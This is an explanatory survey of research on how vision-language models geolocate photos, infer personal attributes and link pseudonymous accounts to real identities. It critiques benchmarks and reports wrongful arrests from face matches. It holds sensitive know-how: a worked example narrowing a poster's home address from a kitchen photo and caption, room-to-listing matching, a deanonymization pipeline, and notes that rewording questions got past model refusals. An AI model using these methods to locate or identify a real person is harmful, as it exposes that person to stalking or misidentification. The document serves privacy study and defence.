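| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Multiple choice | 51.7% | 41.9% | 9.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Open | 46.9% | 20.8% | 26.1 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Multiple choice | 53.3% | 37.1% | 16.3 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Open | 46.9% | 20.3% | 26.7 |

The gain is much larger on open questions, probably because lucky guesses can't raise the oracle's score there. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus answered 212 questions correctly only when it had both inputs, and 77 correctly with a single input but incorrectly with both. It answered another 105 correctly either way and 356 not at all. The 212 are strong evidence that the model combined sound and picture, though the 77 show that adding a second input can also cause errors.

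Part of the gain comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. Their system kept a question only if a model answered it correctly with both inputs and failed with the question alone, the audio alone and the video alone. This is a sensible way to build a test of combined reasoning, but it means we can't use the results to estimate how often ordinary videos require it.

The benchmark measures general reasoning, not privacy. The ring question involves a birth year, but the task never requires the model to identify anyone. Every question also has an answer that the designers put together from known clues, while real posts often contain no answer. But the design would work just as well with questions about a person's home or job, and a privacy study that used it would be much easier to interpret than most existing ones.

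### Reading a test without an image-only run

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (November 2025) addresses privacy directly, but its design has a gap. Its dataset, PRISM, contains more than 500 invented social media users. A language model first creates a profile for each user with 12 attributes, including age, sex, occupation, income, religion and health. The profiles partly follow real statistics. For example, income depends on occupation, and more of the invented users live in regions with more internet users.

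Other steps then generate fictional events in the user's life, topics of interest and posts. One model turns the event, topics and post into a detailed image description, and an image generator creates the picture from it. Each user has two or three sets of images and posts, plus articles on their interests.

The researchers tested six models in two conditions. With text only, a language model analysed the writing before the final step produced a profile. With images added, a second model examined each picture together with its text, and a third combined both sets of clues with the original material. Two AI judges scored every answer from 0 to 100. Averaged over the six models, the results for half of the attributes were:

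| Attribute | Text only | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 18.53 | 92.92 |
| Age | 7.19 | 43.99 |
| Appearance | 4.37 | 28.53 |
| Occupation | 59.25 | 72.24 |
| Location | 49.84 | 47.97 |
| Hobbies | 70.22 | 61.55 |

No model received the images alone, so the large jump for sex may come entirely from the images rather than from combining them with text. That is the most likely explanation for sex and appearance, which a picture of a person usually shows directly. GPT-4V rarely got sex wrong when the 2024 study gave it photos without text. A combined effect is more plausible for occupation, since a picture of a uniform and a post about night shifts can clarify each other, but PRISM can't confirm it.

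The output of the model that examined the pictures can't fill the gap either, because that model also saw the text. The researchers also didn't try mismatched images. Adding images added analysis steps too, which may account for some of the improvement.

With text alone, the models averaged only 18.53 for sex, whereas random guessing would score about 50 if the profiles include similar numbers of men and women. Most likely, many of their answers were some version of "can't tell", which the judges gave few or no points. If so, the images may have made the models answer more often as well as more accurately, and the 74-point difference reflects both effects.

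The score for hobbies fell by almost nine points with images, so they can't have helped overall. People often name their hobbies in posts, so a picture adds little and may distract the model with irrelevant objects. For location, four of the six models did worse with images. Qwen's score fell from 59.69 to 48.98, although Gemini's rose from 50.55 to 56.36. The synthetic images may be one cause, because a generated street doesn't exist and its buildings and signs can't point to a real place as reliably as those in a photo.

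Twenty computer science graduate students also profiled a random subset of the study's users from text and images, averaging 37.1 points. The paper reports an average of 54.25 for Gemini, but Gemini's scores for the 12 attributes average 49.2. The corrected averages for the other models are 41.6 for Qwen, 41.1 for Doubao and 39.1 for GLM, which beat the students by only two points. The students did better than all four models on education and relationship status, and about as well as Gemini on location.

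The difference in speed is clearer. The students took 485.75 minutes and the models took between 56.5 and 196.3. But graduate students in one subject aren't trained investigators, and they were allowed to use search engines and language models, so the comparison isn't strictly between people and AI. The students and the models all had both the images and the text, so the comparison doesn't help establish whether the combination mattered.

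### When the match is wrong

A model that links an account to the wrong person may badly harm that person, even though it hasn't exposed the account's owner. How often a model makes this mistake depends on how many people the observer searches and how good the clues are.

Suppose an observer compares a photo with 100,000 accounts, using a cue that wrongly matches 0.1% of strangers. This leaves about 100 wrong candidates. If the right account is in the collection and also matches, it is one of about 101. A second, independent cue that wrongly matches 1% of strangers reduces the 100 wrong candidates to about one, so if the right account matches again, the observer has roughly two candidates. If the person has no account there, any remaining candidate is a stranger, and the observer can't tell that from the result.

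"About one" is an average, and the chance that at least one stranger passes both checks is 63%. A third independent cue that 1% of people match would reduce the expected number of strangers to 0.01. Hair colour and approximate age would be poor extra cues after a face match, because people with similar faces tend to share them.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give a formula for how trustworthy a match is when some targets aren't in the collection at all. Their study covers text only, but the formula applies to any kind of evidence. Precision is the share of the observer's matches that are correct:

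precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the share of targets who have an account in the collection. Among those targets, *T* is the share that the observer matches correctly and *W* the share matched to the wrong account. *F* is the share of the remaining targets for whom the observer names someone anyway. With invented rates of 80% for *T*, 2% for *W* and 5% for *F*, the same method gives very different results:

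| Targets with an account in the collection | Matches that are correct |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 14% |

A test in which every target has a true match makes a method look more reliable than it will be in practice. The number of candidates also affects the results. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, they set the system so that 90% of its matches would be correct. It found 68.3% of the accounts when searching 1,000 candidates and 55.2% when searching 89,000.

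Careless matching is unreliable when few targets have a match, but an observer can compensate by answering only when very confident. In another experiment, with Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues calculated that their method could find about 9% of the people who had a match, at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had one.

A single cue can badly mislead police. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes how police arrested Richard Dillon in 2023 over an alleged attempt to lure a child. Dillon said he had been more than 300 miles away, but police relied on a face match to dispute this. The authorities later cleared him. Police could have tested the match against independent evidence of his whereabouts.

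In a separate case in Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He says in his complaint that the department's policy treats such matches only as leads (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). In November 2026, a federal judge let the suit against the detective proceed and ruled that an uncorroborated AI match can't justify an arrest.

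### Invented users, AI judges and refusals

Researchers have good reasons to invent users, because they then know every correct answer and don't have to profile people who never agreed to it. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* calls consent for research on real people an often insurmountable problem, but that seems too strong, since Liu and colleagues found volunteers for their study.

Invented posts can make a test understate or overstate how much combined clues reveal. In PRISM, each picture is generated from a description based on the post, so picture and text are likely to repeat each other more than they do in real life. An image generator is also unlikely to add a real church tower that the user never noticed. But a model wrote the posts to fit a profile, so they may contain more clues per sentence than real posts. Qwen and Doubao helped create the dataset and were also among the models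 tested, which could make the clues easier for them to spot.

*What Your Posts Reveal* also uses synthetic users, so its Privacy Exposure Score measures how exposed invented people are. The paper acknowledges that its data can't cover every platform, culture, language and posting style, and excludes long videos and disappearing posts.

Real data has its own biases. Lermen and colleagues needed accounts whose owners they could verify, so they used people who had linked their forum account to LinkedIn, and removed the names and links before testing. In other experiments, they split one person's posts into two artificial accounts. People who link their accounts openly probably take less care to stay anonymous, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. The researchers concede that both methods may overstate how many people an observer can find. They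 expect the rate of wrong matches to carry over better to real anonymous accounts, which is plausible but hard to check, because nobody knows who owns most of them.

AI judges add another uncertainty. PRISM used a Qwen model and GPT-4o as judges and tested models from both families. A judge may give higher scores to answers phrased like its own, and averaging two judges' scores doesn't remove a bias they share. Their 100-point scale also doesn't show what the model got right. A score of 50 for location could mean the right country but the wrong city, or the right city in half of the cases. Lin and colleagues' scoring required less judgement. They marked multiple-choice answers by the chosen letter and used an AI judge only for open questions, whose answers were numbers. When answers are less clear-cut, people should check at least a sample of the judge's decisions.

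Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is. *MultiPriv* counts both refusals and wrong answers as failures, so its scores depend on how often a model refuses as well as what it can infer. This is reasonable for measuring how a model behaves as released, but it is a poor measure of what an observer could get out of the model, since GPT-4V stopped refusing in the 2024 study as soon as the researchers reworded their questions.

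Refusals can also hide the effect of combining sources. A model might answer questions about a caption alone but refuse when a face appears next to it. The score for the combination would then fall even if the caption and face together revealed more. Lermen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting correct matches, wrong matches and cases without a match separately. A privacy test should do the same in every condition, and also separate refusals from answers where the model says it can't tell. Rewording the question or switching models may get past a refusal, whereas a model that says it can't tell may lack the evidence.

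## Checking for location: photos with captions

Location suits this kind of test well because the right answer is a point on the map and the error can be measured as a distance. A correct guess exposes more when it is more precise. Knowing the street may let a stranger find the person's home, while knowing only the country narrows the search very little.

### How closely models can place a scene

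*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 VLMs in an offline copy of Google Street View. The models could turn, zoom and move along the road, as players do in the online game GeoGuessr. On 42 rounds from the game's world championships, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 out of 5,000 points, while the better finalist in each round averaged 4,770. The finalists had only a minute per round, but they could place their guesses on a map.

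A guess *d* kilometres off scores roughly 5,000 × e^(−*d*/1,492) points, so the model's average score corresponds to an error of 207 km and the finalists' to 70 km. A guess one kilometre off loses only about three points. The score therefore reflects whether a guess is in the right region, but barely changes between the right street and the next neighbourhood.

A second task is more useful for judging exposure, because the models had to name the country, state, city or street. The five strongest got the country right in 82–89% of cases and the street in 27–45%, which is only three to five of the 11 street questions. Mao and colleagues had also picked places with helpful clues nearby, such as a street sign around the corner.

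Someone looking at a posted photo can't move around the scene. When the researchers stopped the models from moving too, most scores rose, because moving had used up many of the 40 steps each model was allowed. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 4,646 points, equivalent to an error of about 110 km. In the median round it looked at only 31% of its surroundings, which is still more than one photo shows.

Mukherjee and Trivedi (2026) found in *GeoAgent* that exploring improved accuracy significantly compared with a single still image. The two results are compatible if a few extra views help a lot and walking further adds little. Several photos taken from one balcony in different directions may therefore reveal more than any one of them. Mukherjee and Trivedi also found that models identify countries and continents well but struggle to tell regions apart.

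Low scores can reflect missing answers rather than poor geography. In the championship rounds, 45.7% of all attempts scored zero, mostly because the model gave no answer. On another 80 locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on the ones it answered. It may therefore be able to work out where a person's photo was taken even when it declines to do so.

### Photos like those people post

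Street View images differ from the photos people upload. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 VLMs on four sets of images and found that the results depended heavily on the set. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, placed 61% of images resembling social media posts within 1 km of their true location, compared with 19.1% of about 3,000 Flickr photos. It placed only 11.6% of 500 random street views within 100 km.

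About 85% of the images resembling social media posts contained readable text, so the 61% may be due more to shop names and signs than to recognizing scenery. A "photo alone" therefore often includes text before anyone adds a caption.

For *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Lu and colleagues took 500 iPhone photos in six parts of California to build a set called DoxBench. They staged many as selfies and deliberately included house numbers, licence plates or reflections in some. A guess counted as precise if it was within 1,850 feet (564 m), the radius that California's privacy law uses. On this measure, the reasoning models averaged 11.6% with one guess and 15.0% with three, about twice the rate of 268 people with little experience of locating photos. GPT-5 reached 22.0% with three guesses.

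The photos that matter most were the hardest to locate. Accuracy with one guess was 11 percentage points lower for photos of homes with no person in view than for photos of a person away from home, and almost three points lower still for photos of homes with a person in view. Accuracy with one guess was 3.5% for the reflections.

Luo and colleagues also express the results in bits. For a model that always answers, their formula is:

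bits = log₂(land area of the Earth / (π × median error × mean error))

The score is the number of bits multiplied by 100, so the reasoning models' average of 1,419 corresponds to about 14.2 bits. That would narrow a photo's location from the Earth's 149 million km² of land to about 8,000 km², far larger than a city. But a few guesses in the wrong part of the world can greatly enlarge this area, even if the model places other photos to within a street. For people assessing their own photo, its particular clues are therefore more useful than a model's average.

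### What gives a place away

*GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rates how hard a photo is to locate before deciding how much effort to spend on it. A landmark lowers the difficulty rating most, followed by plenty of readable text, then distinctive architecture and landscape. Vehicles and clothing lower it a little, while poor image quality, rural scenes and interiors raise it. The researchers chose these weights after observing how people locate photos, so the ranking is a sensible guess rather than a measurement.

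Readable text helps VLMs in particular because they learn from pictures and words together. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests how well a simple predictor can infer a photo's location from a model's internal representations. For the larger models trained on text and images, the predictor explained over 40% of the variation in location on average, and up to 80% for landmarks and streets. For models trained only on images, it mostly explained less than 30%. Pictures of signs and text were somewhat easy to locate from the VLMs' representations, but not from those of the image-only models. These results show that the representations contain location information, but not that the models use it when they answer.

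Covering one clue may not help if others remain. When Mao and colleagues removed the top or bottom half of every view, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33%. But the models could still tilt the camera towards the missing half, so the test probably understates how much cropping an ordinary photo would help.

### What search adds

A model without search has to rely on what it learned in training. With search, it can look for similar pictures or check whether a shop it has read about exists in the town it suspects. The GEO-Detective agent does this, and Zhang and colleagues compared it with the OpenAI model o3 on 1,000 Flickr photos:

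| Difficulty | Photos | Right country, o3 | Right country, agent | Right city, o3 | Right city, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 269 | 74.0% | 77.3% | 58.0% | 63.2% |
| Moderate | 281 | 60.1% | 57.7% | 30.2% | 28.8% |
| Difficult | 349 | 35.5% | 40.1% | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| Very difficult | 97 | 25.8% | 28.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% |

The remaining four photos were too hard for both. For moderate photos the agent did slightly worse, and reverse image search on its own lowered country accuracy from 60.1% to 50.9%, probably because it found similar-looking places elsewhere.

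Search also made the model answer more often. On difficult photos, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 45.8% to 22.6%. Per 100 photos, the model gave 23 more answers but named the right country in fewer than five more. The share of its answers with the right country fell from about 65% to 52%, so an observer using such an agent gets more leads but also more false ones.

Search helps most when there is something specific to look up. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen et al., 2025) found that search slightly lowered accuracy on 500 panoramas where the model only had to choose the country, but improved answers by about 6.5% in relative terms on 310 images with enough detail to find the street or town. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search placed 65.6% of the images from YouTube within 1 km, but only 6.4% of those from the Chinese site Bilibili. The YouTube images came mostly from Europe and America, so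 the same photo habits may expose people more in some countries than in others. All these images came from videos in which a person worked out the location, so they contained more clues than an average holiday photo.

Models also need to learn which search results to trust. *REVERSE* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model whose image search pointed clearly to Zuccotti Park in New York. The model rejected the result because the buildings looked like Chicago, then relied on a second search that led to the wrong city. After training on location and search, a model of the same size identified the park correctly.

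On the same Flickr collection that Grainge and colleagues used, the trained model placed 22.5% of photos within 1 km of their true location. This was more than GPT-4.1 managed a year earlier, although the trained model has only 4 billion parameters. Its accuracy within 25 km rose from 32.3% to 42.5% after training on 4 million photos with known locations, and to 48.3% after training with search. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the model learned from those photos. On a second collection, with more everyday scenes and fewer landmarks, the trained model placed only 27.5% of photos within 25 km, and an older method that compares photos with a database did better.

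### Adding a caption: the KoreaGEO study

In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) tested how captions affect a model's ability to locate a photo. Their benchmark, KoreaGEO, contains 1,080 Street View images from South Korea. The images cover four groups of cities and counties, from Seoul to rural areas, and nine types of place, such as homes, markets, stations and temples. Ten models released by April 2025 had to give coordinates under three conditions: with the image alone, with an everyday caption, and with a caption that revealed the place.

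The model o3 invented the captions. It received each image with the place name and address, and wrote two or three sentences in Korean in the style of a social media post. Everyday captions could mention a street or a subway station but no proper names, while revealing captions had to include the name of the place. Three native speakers judged 120 captions and thought a person had written 63% of them.

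The table gives the share of images that each model placed within 1 km:

| Model | Image only | With everyday caption | With revealing caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.93% | 16.57% | 56.48% |
| o3 | 9.91% | 13.89% | 46.48% |
| GPT-4o | 7.59% | 5.83% | 46.20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.19% | 4.54% | 27.31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.73% | 4.65% | 42.41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.80% | 4.07% | 17.96% |
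| HyperCLOVA X | 3.75% | 1.85% | 8.89% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 3.06% | 2.87% | 21.85% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 2.96% | 1.98% | 15.60% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.83% | 1.85% | 1.57% |

With the everyday caption, four models improved and six got worse. o3 placed about 150 images within 1 km, up from 107, while GPT-4o dropped from 82 to 63. The revealing caption helped every model, most of them greatly.

With the revealing caption, o3 was within 20 km for 96.5% of images, within 1 km for 46.5% and within 100 m for only 7.1%. The models could miss a named place by more than a kilometre because they had no map and had to produce the coordinates from memory. A real observer who reads the same caption can look the name up, so these figures understate the exposure.

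The study doesn't show how much the photo contributed, because no condition gave the models the caption without the image. The paper's appendices contain instructions only for the three conditions in the table. Calculating the single-modality oracle would require a caption-only run. The revealing captions may have provided most of the location information, since they named the place. The researchers also didn't test mismatched captions.

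Wang and colleagues asked Gemini to judge whether each model had relied on the image or the text when given everyday captions. Gemini usually concluded that the model had relied mostly on the image, with some help from the text. But it based this on the models' output, and an explanation can mention a sign that had no effect on the guess.

Two other details make the smaller differences hard to interpret. First, the instructions varied between conditions. With the image alone, for example, the models had to infer an address and explain their reasoning step by step, whereas with the revealing caption they gave only coordinates. Second, o3, which gained most from the everyday captions, had written them itself when it had the address, so the captions may contain hints that o3 was especially likely to pick up. The drop for GPT-4o and the gain for o3 therefore shouldn't count as precise measurements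 of the effect of ordinary captions.

### Why a vague caption can mislead

Wang and colleagues suspect that a phrase such as "a convenience store near a subway" leads models to focus on the wrong details. The phrase fits thousands of places, but a model may still give weight to any shopfront that seems to match it. The phrase may also strengthen an existing bias. The models in KoreaGEO often mistook medium-sized cities for Seoul, and a mention of a subway would make Seoul seem even more likely.

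Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, studied a related case in which the hint was true but imprecise. They gave five VLMs street-level photos from 109 sites in 30 cities, each with a sentence saying the user had taken the photo near a certain place. The place was 0.5 to 6 km away. The models repeated that place as their answer almost equally often whether it was near or far, and whether or not people commonly use it to describe their location.

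When a photo gave few clues to its location, the models answered with the place named in the hint, so the typical error was exactly the distance between that place and the true location. With a more informative photo, the typical error was 0.24 to 0.69 times that distance. If the hint names a station 3 km away, the typical error would be 3 km with the first kind of photo and roughly 0.7 to 2.1 km with the second. One of the five models was less accurate with the true hint than with no hint.

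A clear photo posted with the caption "near the station" can narrow down the location much further than the caption alone, while a blurry one adds little.

Zhang and Wang also asked the models whether a photo came from within 150 m of a claimed place. None could reliably tell true claims from false ones. When they wrongly accepted a claim, they reported at least 80% confidence in 83.8% of cases. A VLM's agreement with a guessed street is therefore poor evidence that the guess is right.

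### Covering signs and taking new photos

KoreaGEO also shows how much the models relied on text within the images. Given only the image, the ten models located on average 35.2% of scenes with text to within 20 km, and 27.9% of scenes without it. Among scenes with text, those with public transport signs were the easiest to locate, at 40.4%. The models located 13.6% of rural scenes and 37.4% of urban ones. Interiors were slightly easier than outdoor scenes, perhaps because they contained more text. That result contradicts GEO-Detective's weights, though only 73 of the images were interiors. At street level, homes and natural landscapes were the hardest to locate.

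The researchers then covered the important text in 120 images of shopping and leisure areas and compared how well seven models located the images before and after. Gemini placed 28 images within 1 km of the correct location before and 21 after. GPT-4o fell from 16 to 11, but o3 only from 20 to 19. The smaller models often lost much more accuracy at coarser distances. GPT-4.1 nano, for example, placed 69.2% of the images within 100 km before and 42.5% after.

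Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary users can protect themselves effectively this way. That seems too optimistic for the stronger models, since it made little difference to o3. *Not Where You Think* proposes subtler edits that reduce location leakage while keeping a picture usable.

The models might also have seen these Street View images in training and remembered them. To check this, the researchers took 270 new photos in Seoul and compared the models' accuracy on them with their accuracy on the 270 Street View images of the city. On the new photos, Gemini's accuracy within 1 km fell from 28.5% to 23.7%, while o3's rose from 23.3% to 28.2% and GPT-4o's hardly changed. Memory may have helped Gemini a little, but it can't explain the results as a whole. The comparison is approximate because the new photos were sharper, had clearer text and may have shown different places.

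Even GPT-4.1 nano located 98.5% of the new photos to within 20 km, but this is less impressive than it looks because the models tend to answer "Seoul" anyway, which is always correct in a test set from Seoul. The question-only run described earlier is meant to catch this kind of success.

### From a room to an address

Someone can find the address of a kitchen or bedroom by matching a photo of it to a picture whose address is known, even if nothing in the room points to a town or street. Cox (2026) reports in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, an article on the news site 404 Media, that police now do this with a tool called Raven. Officers give it a photo of an interior, and it finds the property almost instantly. Graylark Technologies makes Raven, which it previously called GeoSpy. The Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office have both bought access.

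Cox reports that Raven clearly draws on sites like Zillow, which lists American homes for sale or rent, and Airbnb, which offers short stays. Such listings typically include photos of every room along with the address or at least the area. If the window, fireplace and floor in a posted photo match those in a listing, the observer can get the location from the listing. This is linkage, as with the chipped mug, except that the second record is an advertisement the resident may never have seen. A previous owner, landlord or estate agent may have put it online years ago.

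The tool can match a room only if the home has appeared in one of its listings and still looks similar. Matches are less certain for flats with standard kitchens and identical layouts. Suppose a room wrongly matches one listing in 100,000. Searching a million listings would then give about ten false matches. If a caption reveals the city and only 20,000 of the listings are there, the expected number falls to 0.2. A caption that names only a city can therefore help someone find a home's address from a photo of a room.

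### A worked assessment

Suppose the hospital worker's photo of the cake, with the tram stop and church tower behind it, has the caption "Finally a kitchen with a view! Shame the number 9 still wakes me up." The file contains no metadata, and the observer doesn't know where she lives. As in the earlier example, the tower could be visible from 30 of the city's 300 tram stops. Line 9 serves 20 stops, and the tower could be visible from three of them.

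| Step | What the observer uses | Finest location reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caption alone | Probably the country, from the language |
| 2 | Photo alone | The city, from the colours of a tram at the stop, and 30 possible stops |
| 3 | Photo and caption | Three stops, and so a few streets |
| 4 | The view, compared with pictures of the three stops | One stop and the row of buildings facing it |
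| 5 | The kitchen, matched to an old listing | The address |

The caption alone reveals little because many cities have a line 9. The photo reveals more, but the observer has to recognise the tram's colours, and the models' record suggests they would get the country right more often than the city. At step 3, combining the two gives a more precise location than either gives alone. As before, the caption also suggests that this is her home.

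The last two steps are less certain. Step 4 needs a reasonably sharp background, and a VLM's answer may be wrong even if it matches one of the three stops. Step 5 works only if someone has advertised the flat with pictures of that kitchen. If the observer has confused the tower with a similar one, all three stops may be wrong, and the observer can't detect the mistake from the caption because line 9 passes other churches too.

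If she deletes the sentence about the tram, the observer again has 30 possible stops. If she hides the tower instead, 20 remain. If she keeps the caption but crops out the whole window, the observer can identify only the country, unless the kitchen matches a listing.

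## Checking for identity: faces, names and accounts

An address may be enough for someone who wants to turn up at the hospital worker's door, but it doesn't identify her. Several people may live in the building, and none of her posts contains her name. An observer usually has to find it elsewhere, first by matching a face or an object in her picture to another picture. Text near the second picture, such as a caption or a username, may give a name, which leads to further records, such as a staff page or an old account.

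### From an unnamed picture to a name

Suppose her pseudonymous account has a profile picture that shows her face, and the choir's website has a group photo of 24 singers. If the caption lists the names row by row, an observer who recognises her in the second row can find her name. If it lists them alphabetically, the observer has 24 names, or perhaps 14 after discarding the men's. Some captions name only the conductor or the photographer, and a careless observer or model may mistake that name for hers.

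If she hides her face but wears the same hand-knitted cardigan in both pictures, the cardigan can connect them, as the chipped mug did. A shop-bought cardigan would be a weaker match.

How much the name then reveals depends on how common it is and how thoroughly the person has linked their own accounts. A rare username can be more useful to an observer than a real name that thousands of people share. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Profiling for Pennies* that many people use the same nickname or profile picture on several platforms, and that personal pages often link to their owner's other accounts.

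Text in a picture can also reveal a person's name. Some platforms run text recognition on uploads, so a search can find words on a whiteboard that the person never typed. File metadata sometimes includes names too. In one test, Chen and colleagues' system collected 49 images, seven of which still had metadata revealing details such as the creator, camera model and location. Of 49 PDF files, 15 revealed their author.

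### Recognising a face and linking records

Reports that "AI identified someone" can refer to different abilities. Face recognition software converts a face into a list of numbers, called a faceprint, and compares it with a collection of stored faceprints. It can find only people whose faces are in that collection, and can name them only if the collection or a linked web page includes their names.

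A VLM can compare two pictures it is given, but this helps an observer only after a person or a search tool has found the second picture. Linking records is broader because the model may not need a face. For example, it could match the address on a parcel to the same address on an invoice.

When a model names someone who isn't famous, the name rarely comes from its memory. Chen and colleagues gave five models the full names and affiliations of 30 researchers and asked for facts about them, without web search. The best model got 6.7% of its facts right, and the other four got none. Models that recall so little about people from their names are unlikely to recognise them from their faces.

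Whether an unnamed picture exposes someone therefore depends largely on what other material the observer has or can find. Once the observer has that material, a model's skill at linking it to the picture matters too, and researchers have measured that skill separately.

### Linking records about invented people

*MultiPriv*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this skill on 40 invented people, each with ten images and a detailed text description. The material includes faces, fingerprints, identity cards, medical reports and travel records. Each person's records are consistent with each other, so the medical report, for instance, matches the identity card.

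The benchmark has nine tasks. Four test perception: noticing direct identifiers such as names, noticing indirect ones such as health status, copying out private details, and marking where they appear in the picture. The other five test reasoning about a particular person. A model has to judge whether different images show the same person, infer one fact from another, attach known facts to the right person, and complete two harder tasks:

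- **Chained reasoning** means following several clues in a row, for example from a face to a place and from the place to an identity. The score is the average share of the steps that the model completes.
- **Cross-modal association** means connecting a clue in a text with a clue in a picture to infer a sensitive fact about a particular person. The score is the share of tasks that the model gets right.

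The developers evaluated more than 50 models and list reasoning results for 18 of them. Eleven of the 18 scored at least 80% across the reasoning tasks. In the table below, the two middle columns give English results, and the other columns combine English and Chinese.

| Model | All reasoning tasks | Chained reasoning | Cross-modal association | Refusals | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
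| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 87% | 87.8% | 96.3% | 1% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 86.7% | 92.6% | 0% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 78.3% | 96.3% | 4% | 87% |
| QvQ-72B | 63% | 64.2% | 85.2% | 9% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 40.3% | 74.1% | 39% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 32.8% | 88.9% | 45% | 91% |

Qwen's score of 87.8% for chained reasoning includes partly completed chains. The model completed every step in 80% of the English chains. In Chinese, its chained-reasoning score fell to 73.1%, although its score for cross-modal association hardly changed.

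The cross-modal scores are less precise than they look. All the English scores are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the task has only 27 questions and that the best models missed one. If so, Qwen and Llama differ by a single question.

### Why refusals lower the scores

GPT-5 comes last in the table, but it is a capable model that often declines to answer. *MultiPriv* counts refusals as failures, which lowers the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-4o. On English questions that ask a model to infer one personal fact directly from another, GPT-5 got only 1.2% right, which the developers attribute to its safety training. It also failed at the first step in 57% of the English chains, as you would expect from a model that refuses.

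When GPT-5 did answer, it was right 91% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it refused could differ, because those may be harder or of another kind. But the figure makes it implausible that GPT-5 is only half as good as Qwen at linking records.

Giving GPT-5 more time to reason made it refuse more often. At the lowest reasoning setting it refused 30% of the questions and scored 50%, while at the highest it refused 68% and scored 10%. Models in the Qwen family hardly ever refuse, so the versions trained to reason at length scored a few points higher than the ordinary ones.

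A commercial chatbot's refusal offers little protection against someone who has already collected the records, because they can use a model that answers instead. The smallest Qwen model in the comparison has 4 billion parameters, can run on a good laptop, and scored 87.1%, almost the same as the version eight times its size.

### From invented people to real ones

Success on *MultiPriv* shows that many models can connect a face, a document and a line of text when given all three. Anyone with a folder of a person's screenshots and letters, including someone who shouldn't have it, can expect a current model to sort the contents correctly most of the time.

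Finding a stranger is much harder than the benchmark's task, which doesn't require models to search the web or pick one person out of thousands. Its developers built stable links into each profile, often through explicit identifiers such as a name or a face, but a real pseudonymous account may contain neither. Real records also contradict each other because people move house, change their names and post pictures of their friends' homes.

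When asked in English whether different pictures showed the same person, Qwen3-VL-32B was right 80.4% of the time. That is accurate enough to be useful for comparing a few pictures, but a search through thousands of strangers with an error rate anywhere near 20% would produce mostly false matches.

Models are also limited by perception, since they can only connect details they have read correctly. In English, the 32-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family copied details from identity documents exactly 77.4% of the time, location and travel details 19.7% of the time, and social details, such as employer or hobbies, 23.8% of the time. A relationship that shows only in how two people stand together is probably much harder to extract than a printed name, which is one of the easier details.

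The scores also don't measure how much combining modalities contributes. The benchmark excludes text-only leaks, so there is no text-only run to compare with the cross-modal results.

### How far text alone goes

Text alone can be enough to identify people. In a February 2026 study, Lermen and colleagues used no images, and their experiment with LinkedIn and Hacker News reached up to 68.3% recall (the share of findable people that the system finds) at 90% precision.

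The method uses a language model to condense each person's posts into a short profile of jobs, places and interests. A search then finds the 100 most similar candidates. One model selects the most likely match, and a second checks that choice and assigns a confidence level. If the confidence is too low, the system names nobody.

An older technique that compares fixed categories, such as employers, cities and programming languages, found only 0.1% of the people at the same precision. The language models do better partly because of checking. At 99% precision, similarity search alone found 4.4% of the people, and adding the selection and checking steps raised this to 45.1%.

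Lermen and colleagues also tested an agent that searched the open web. They gave it descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, without their names, links or other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no name for the rest. Each search cost $1 to $4. The descriptions still mentioned institutions and the names of people connected to the user, which made these users much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users.

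A smaller test used people whose names had really been withheld. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The agent tried to identify 33 who had talked about their earlier research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They had no official list to check against, so the true number is uncertain.

People who write more are much easier to identify. In another experiment, the researchers matched people's comments in a general film forum to their comments in smaller film forums, using only their opinions about films. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

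### What a picture adds to text

A picture may add nothing when someone writes a lot, because their text may already be enough to identify them. Pictures matter more for people who write little. Someone who posts three words under each photo gives a text-only system almost nothing to compare, but their face or living room may still match a picture elsewhere.

A picture can also connect accounts that have no topic in common. The hospital worker might write about her shifts on one account and only about running on the other. Comparing the text would provide little evidence that both accounts are hers, but photos with the same window in the background could link them.

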